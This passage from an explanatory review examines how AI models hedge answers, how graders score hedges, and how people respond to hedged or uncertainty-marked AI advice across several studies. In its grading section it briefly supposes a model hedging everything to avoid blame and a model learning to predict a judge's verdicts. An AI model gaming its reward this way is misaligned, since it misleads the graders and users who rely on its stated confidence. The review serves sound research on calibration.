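The last two rules produce the ranking that Fein and colleagues recommend, with unhedged right answers at the top and unhedged wrong ones at the bottom. A fixed bonus can repair GPT-4o's grades because GPT-4o already penalized hedging more in right answers than in wrong ones, but the bonus would need recalculating for every judge and probably every kind of answer. Assigning numbers to phrases has a similar weakness, since Liu and colleagues found that how often answers with a given phrase are right varies between datasets.

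### The case for marking hedges down

Hedges are some evidence of error, and a grader with no better evidence should use them. In Sadi and colleagues' data, a grader who accepted every answer would be right 55.7% of the time, and one who rejected only the hedged ones would be right 60.4% of the time. Rejecting hedged answers helps here because the models were wrong so often. If a model hedged its right and wrong answers as often as these models hedged theirs, but only 10% of its answers were wrong, rejecting the hedged ones would lower the grader's accuracy from 90% to 82.5%.

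When grades are used in training, repeatedly marking hedged answers down also tends to teach the model to drop its hedges, so graders lose the warning that an answer may be wrong. A penalty based on wording alone is therefore much easier to defend in a one-off check than in training. Scoring rules that compare the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct avoid this problem, because an accurate warning raises the score.

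Another argument is that a vague or doubtful answer is less useful. Someone who asks for a date and gets "sometime in autumn" learns less than they wanted, and someone who gets the right date after "I'm not sure" may still have to look it up. Correctness plus Brier already accounts for doubt, because a right answer given with 60% confidence earns 0.84 instead of 1. A grader can handle vagueness separately by counting a reply that never commits to an answer as "I don't know" and giving it whatever credit the threshold rule allows. Deducting points for the words "I think" would penalize specific answers as if they were vague.

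The most serious worry is that a model could hedge everything to avoid blame. Scoring calibration error alone wouldn't prevent this, because a model can give every answer the same confidence and still be perfectly calibrated. Correctness plus Brier does better. Suppose a model is certain of half its answers and has a 50% chance of being right on the rest. If it reports 75% confidence every time, its average reward is 0.5625. If it reports 100% on the first half and 50% on the rest, it gets 0.625. Under this rule, blanket hedging always earns less than reporting the actual chances, and the loss is larger when those chances vary more from question to question. The threshold rule also discourages a blanket "I don't know", since a model that never answers scores zero and gives up all the points it could have expected to earn.

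All of these rules require knowing which answers are right. If GPT-4o's verdicts were used instead, a model would learn to predict those verdicts. Even for plain answers, the best confidence for it to state would be 93% when it was certain of being right and 18% when it was certain of being wrong, because those are the chances that GPT-4o would accept the answer. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that marking errors may carry over into a model's confidence. If the judge also reacts to hedges, the model learns to predict that reaction too. A developer could prevent this by removing the hedge before the judge checks the answer, then scoring the stated confidence separately against the verdict.

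## Whether hedges help people catch errors

Hedges help people catch errors if they appear mostly on wrong answers. When researchers used an answer key to decide which answers to hedge, people accepted far fewer wrong answers and rejected only slightly more right ones. Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty have had more mixed results, because that uncertainty is often a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

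### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A model's internal probabilities are often a better guide to whether it is right than its wording is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information people miss and how much of it better wording could convey. In the study, 301 people in the United States read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

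The researchers chose questions on which each model's internal confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. This made errors more common than usual. GPT-4o mini, for example, got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the chosen ones.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations that the models had written without any instructions about certainty. One explanation began "The answer is [A] Velocity". People did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

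The other 179 participants read explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers assigned these levels regardless of the model's actual confidence. Each level came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People gave higher estimates when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

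Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the model's confidence determined the wording. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above 75%. The table compares people's estimates with the model's internal confidence. Calibration error is in percentage points.

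| Model | Calibration error: default wording | Matched wording | Model's confidence | AUROC: default wording | Matched wording | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | 29.1 | 22.5 | 15.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Matched wording closed about two-thirds of the AUROC gap between people and the model for GPT-3.5, half of it for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM2.

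This was a simulation, however. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. That choice doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the average AUROC for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65. They also got similar results from another 81 people, who read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure.

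It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hedges. The most confident explanations began "I am sure", and the second experiment had no plain version for comparison. Some hedged explanations also argued against their own answers. One, about two carts that collide and stick together, ended by naming a different option as correct, which would make most readers doubt the answer even without a hedge.

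On the exam questions, people also chose their own answers, and matched wording did not make these choices more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right. But a grader only has to reject wrong answers, so the improvement in AUROC matters more for grading than the lack of improvement in people's own answers.

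### Learning how far to trust Marvin

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can learn how reliable a system's wording is, using three further versions of the Marvin game with new players for each. In every round, players saw Marvin's full answer, decided whether to rely on it and then got feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, each naming the country's largest city other than its capital.

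In one version, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. Players made the correct choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds. In the early rounds they relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with hedges. After about 20 rounds, these figures were 99% and about 1%.

In the two other versions, Marvin's wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and perfect in the remaining 30.

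| Marvin's misleading answers | Correct choices, first 20 rounds | Correct choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The 76% is close to the 75% that players would get by simply following the wording, since five of the 20 answers were misleading. Players who had seen confident errors still made about four wrong choices in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording was never misleading, while players who had seen misplaced hedges made fewer than one.

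Zhou and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to correct their view of an overconfident system. They report that players who used the overconfident system relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in what they call the control setting. But people in the control condition relied on hedged answers 9.5% of the time, so the 3% matches the version with perfect wording better.

Some of the lasting harm probably came from excessive distrust. If players relied on 9% of the hedged answers in the last 30 rounds, that would account for only one or two of their four wrong choices. In the others, they must have looked up correct answers that Marvin had stated with certainty. A grader who reacted the same way to a few confident mistakes would start rejecting correct answers.

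The game had only 25 players per version, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but couldn't use the wording, so the scores are probably too high. The players also got feedback after every choice, and for most or all of the game the wording was a perfect guide to the answer, advantages that graders rarely have.

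### What happens when hedges are misplaced

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place and where. The person can't see which piece the AI picks, and many pieces look alike. For example, an AI told to place the pink spiral might choose one that turns the wrong way.

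The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who judged the AI's moves from the other player's point of view. They could accept a move, ask the AI to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece in only 36% of the moves.

One group of participants saw only the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. Two more groups saw the description with hedges added to some moves. For one, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one, and added a hedge when its estimates were widely spread. A fifth group saw the original messages and the board.

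The last column of the table estimates how many correct decisions each group would make in 100 moves. A decision is correct if the group accepts a right move or doesn't accept a wrong one.

| What people saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | Correct decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 43 |
| Message and description | 57% | 79% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 36% | 74% | 67 |
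| Description, with hedges from the model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 54 |
| Original message and the board | 30% | 65% | 68 |

With only the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding a description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, because people could check the piece against the instruction. Adding hedges on known errors lowered it by about 21 more points. Both reductions were statistically significant, though the second was only barely so (p = 0.049). People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board.

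Adding hedges based on the model's uncertainty to the description did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones. Both kinds of hedge lowered how confident the AI seemed by about 50 points out of 100 on the moves where they appeared, so the difference in results came from where the researchers placed them.

#### Effects on individual moves

Poelitz and colleagues also compared the same moves with and without hedges:

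| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted by the group that saw hedges | Evidence for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known error, with a hedge | 59% | 34% | Significant (p = 0.014) |
| Right move, none hedged (answer-key group) | 79% | 74% | Not significant |
| Error that the model's uncertainty flagged | 57% | 41% | Not significant (p = 0.22) |
| Right move that the model's uncertainty flagged | 87% | 49% | Descriptive only |
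| Error that the model's uncertainty missed | 56% | 62% | Easily due to chance |

The drop from 87% to 49% is large, but it comes from only 13 moves. When Poelitz and colleagues tested all the right moves together, the drop was 18 points and not significant (p = 0.09). The rise from 56% to 62% could also be due to chance, if a 16-point drop in the same comparison could be. If the rise were real, it would matter because it would mean that people took a missing hedge as a sign that a move was safe.

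Of the 42 moves flagged by the model's uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. On the moves in the study, the probability that GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). The experiment therefore tested hedges that carried almost no information, and a model whose uncertainty tracked its errors better might produce more useful ones.

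Other tests by Poelitz and colleagues help explain why the signal was weak. When they added similar pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty barely changed. The model often shifted its confidence to a single look-alike instead of dividing it among several. Hedges based on that stated uncertainty will therefore miss many mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 behaved similarly.

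#### How precise a hedge has to be

These figures also give a rough idea of how precise hedges need to be. Hedges from the model's uncertainty lowered acceptance of flagged errors by 16 points and acceptance of flagged right moves by 38. If a share w of the hedged moves is wrong, the hedges produce more correct decisions only when

16w > 38(1 − w), or w > 38 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.70.

So about 70% of the hedged moves would have to be wrong for these hedges to break even, and the actual share was just below that. In the five models that Sadi and colleagues studied, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, so those hedges would not break even either if readers reacted the same way. The estimate is very rough, since neither drop is statistically reliable. It also treats both errors as equally harmful, but someone who doesn't accept a right move may lose only the time it takes to ask a question.

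### When uncertainty displays replace checking

Information about uncertainty can make people check an answer less, even though hedges are supposed to make them check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links supplied with the answer or search the internet before deciding.

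One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw it as a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. None of the groups saw hedges in the text itself.

People who saw the step-by-step diagram opened fewer links and searched the internet less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer. Word shading did not significantly change how much people checked, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate, and average accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

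Checking less can save time when the answer is right. People who saw the diagram checked less when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so they may have been using the scores to decide which answers to check. But this didn't make them more accurate. One likely reason is that the scores were unreliable. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, since current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Someone who checks only the answers with high stated uncertainty will miss errors that the model states confidently.

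The three displays also used different estimates. The percentages for the whole answer and for each step came from the model's written output, while the word shading came from its internal probabilities. Differences between the groups could therefore come from the estimates as well as the displays.

#### Two accounts of an experiment with worded hedges

In "I'm Not Sure, But…", a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people answered medical questions with the help of an AI that sometimes hedged. Later papers describe its results differently. Villavicencio and colleagues, who adapted many of their measures from the experiment, report that the phrase "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on the AI when it was wrong, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Poelitz and colleagues report that hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving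 their accuracy.

On the first account, hedges helped people avoid errors, while on the second they only made people more reluctant to accept answers. Hedges reduced reliance on both accounts, so the experiment is better evidence for that than for an improvement in judgment. If the wording does matter, this may be because "I'm not sure" clearly expresses doubt about the particular answer, while an impersonal hedge might mean only that doctors disagree.

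### Too much caution

A warning can also make people ignore good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested this with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

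One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument for an answer without the answer. As in the medical experiment, no group saw a hedge in words about a particular answer.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

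| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting lowered the share of people who followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. It also appeared to lower the share who followed right advice by 14 points. This drop was not significant, but its size suggests that much of the effect came from people becoming more cautious about all advice. The results for implied answers were similar.

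The fixed reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the same reminder appeared with every answer, so it gave no clue about which were wrong. It could only have helped by making people think harder about the advice. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the improvement did not appear in the estimation task, and with this many comparisons, one result at p = 0.04 could be a coincidence. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see all the time.

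The weak results for highlighting don't necessarily apply to phrases such as "I'm not sure". A model may give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would fit, so highlighting it can warn readers about the phrasing rather than the fact. Participants who saw this highlighting also found the advice less accurate and less helpful than those who saw ordinary advice, and it raised their confidence less.

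None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy on the logic questions. Across all groups, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one, so a rise in confidence was not a sign that they had chosen well.

### When overstated confidence helps

If people underuse good advice, making it sound more certain can improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, a study by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou, found this in four tasks. Groups of 50 people judged which period a painting came from, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a landmark was in, or how someone had answered a census question. A 2022 news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*,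 summarizes the work.

Participants gave an answer and a confidence level, then saw the AI's. For about half of them, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example by raising 70% to 80%. That group's final answers were about 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate, depending on the task.

Exaggerated confidence helped because the AI was better at the tasks than the participants were. People often changed their minds when it stated 80% or 90% confidence but tended to ignore it at 60% or 70%, even though its advice was still worth taking. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and the AI is right 65% of the time. If the person ignores the AI when it states 65% confidence but follows it when it exaggerates to 80%, the exaggeration raises their accuracy by ten percentage points.

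The researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence in both right and wrong answers, so people followed more of both. People's results improved because the AI was usually right, so the improvement doesn't mean that the exaggeration helped them catch errors. The same approach would probably have done harm with Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, where almost two-thirds of the moves were wrong.

A grader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be 90% accurate but will catch no errors. Overstated confidence could therefore improve a grader's overall accuracy while making the grades less useful for finding mistakes. The participants saw confidence as a level on a scale, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to phrases like "I think" or "I'm certain".

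### Rewriting answers with better-placed hedges

As models become more accurate, they need to be more selective about when they hedge. At the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong would be wrong in 20% of its hedged answers, far below the roughly 70% needed to break even in the puzzle experiment. If readers reacted to these hedges as people did in that experiment, most of the answers they rejected because of them would be right.

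Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that rewrites an answer to express a more suitable level of confidence. It first estimates how confident the model should be. In the most successful version, the model answers the same question 20 times, and the system counts how many answers mean the same as the most common one.

The system then corrects this estimate using questions with known answers. If μ is the original estimate, the corrected one is

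μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b),

where logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers choose w and b to make the estimates fit the model's record of right and wrong answers. If the model is usually overconfident, for example, the correction lowers its estimates.

Finally, the system looks for suitable hedges in a list that records how confident each one sounds. It passes the five closest matches to a language model, which rewrites the answer accordingly.

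Yeh and colleagues tested the system on five models' answers to three sets of questions. They used 30% of each set to fit the correction and the rest to test it. The version based on repeated answers lowered the calibration error of the wording by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. The system also worked better than telling the models to hedge when unsure.

The readers in these tests were three small language models, not people. Yeh and colleagues usefully checked the models' judgments against human ratings of how confident different statements sounded. But the same three models had also rated the hedges in the system's list, so the system chose words to suit the models that would later judge it. The main experiments did not test whether people accepted fewer wrong answers after the rewriting.

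Lower calibration error doesn't guarantee that hedges will help people catch errors, since well-calibrated wording may still not separate right answers from wrong ones. The correction formula can't improve that separation. When w is positive, it keeps the estimates in the same order, so a wrong answer that started with a higher estimate than a right one still has a higher estimate afterward. Separating them better requires a better original estimate, such as one based on repeated answers instead of the model's first choice of words.

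The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues could serve as a model for testing the system with people. One group would grade the original answers, another would grade rewritten answers that make the same factual claims, and a third could grade answers with the hedges moved to random places among them. Researchers could then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. If the rewritten answers helped people no more than the randomly placed hedges did, any benefit would come from general caution and not from better placement.
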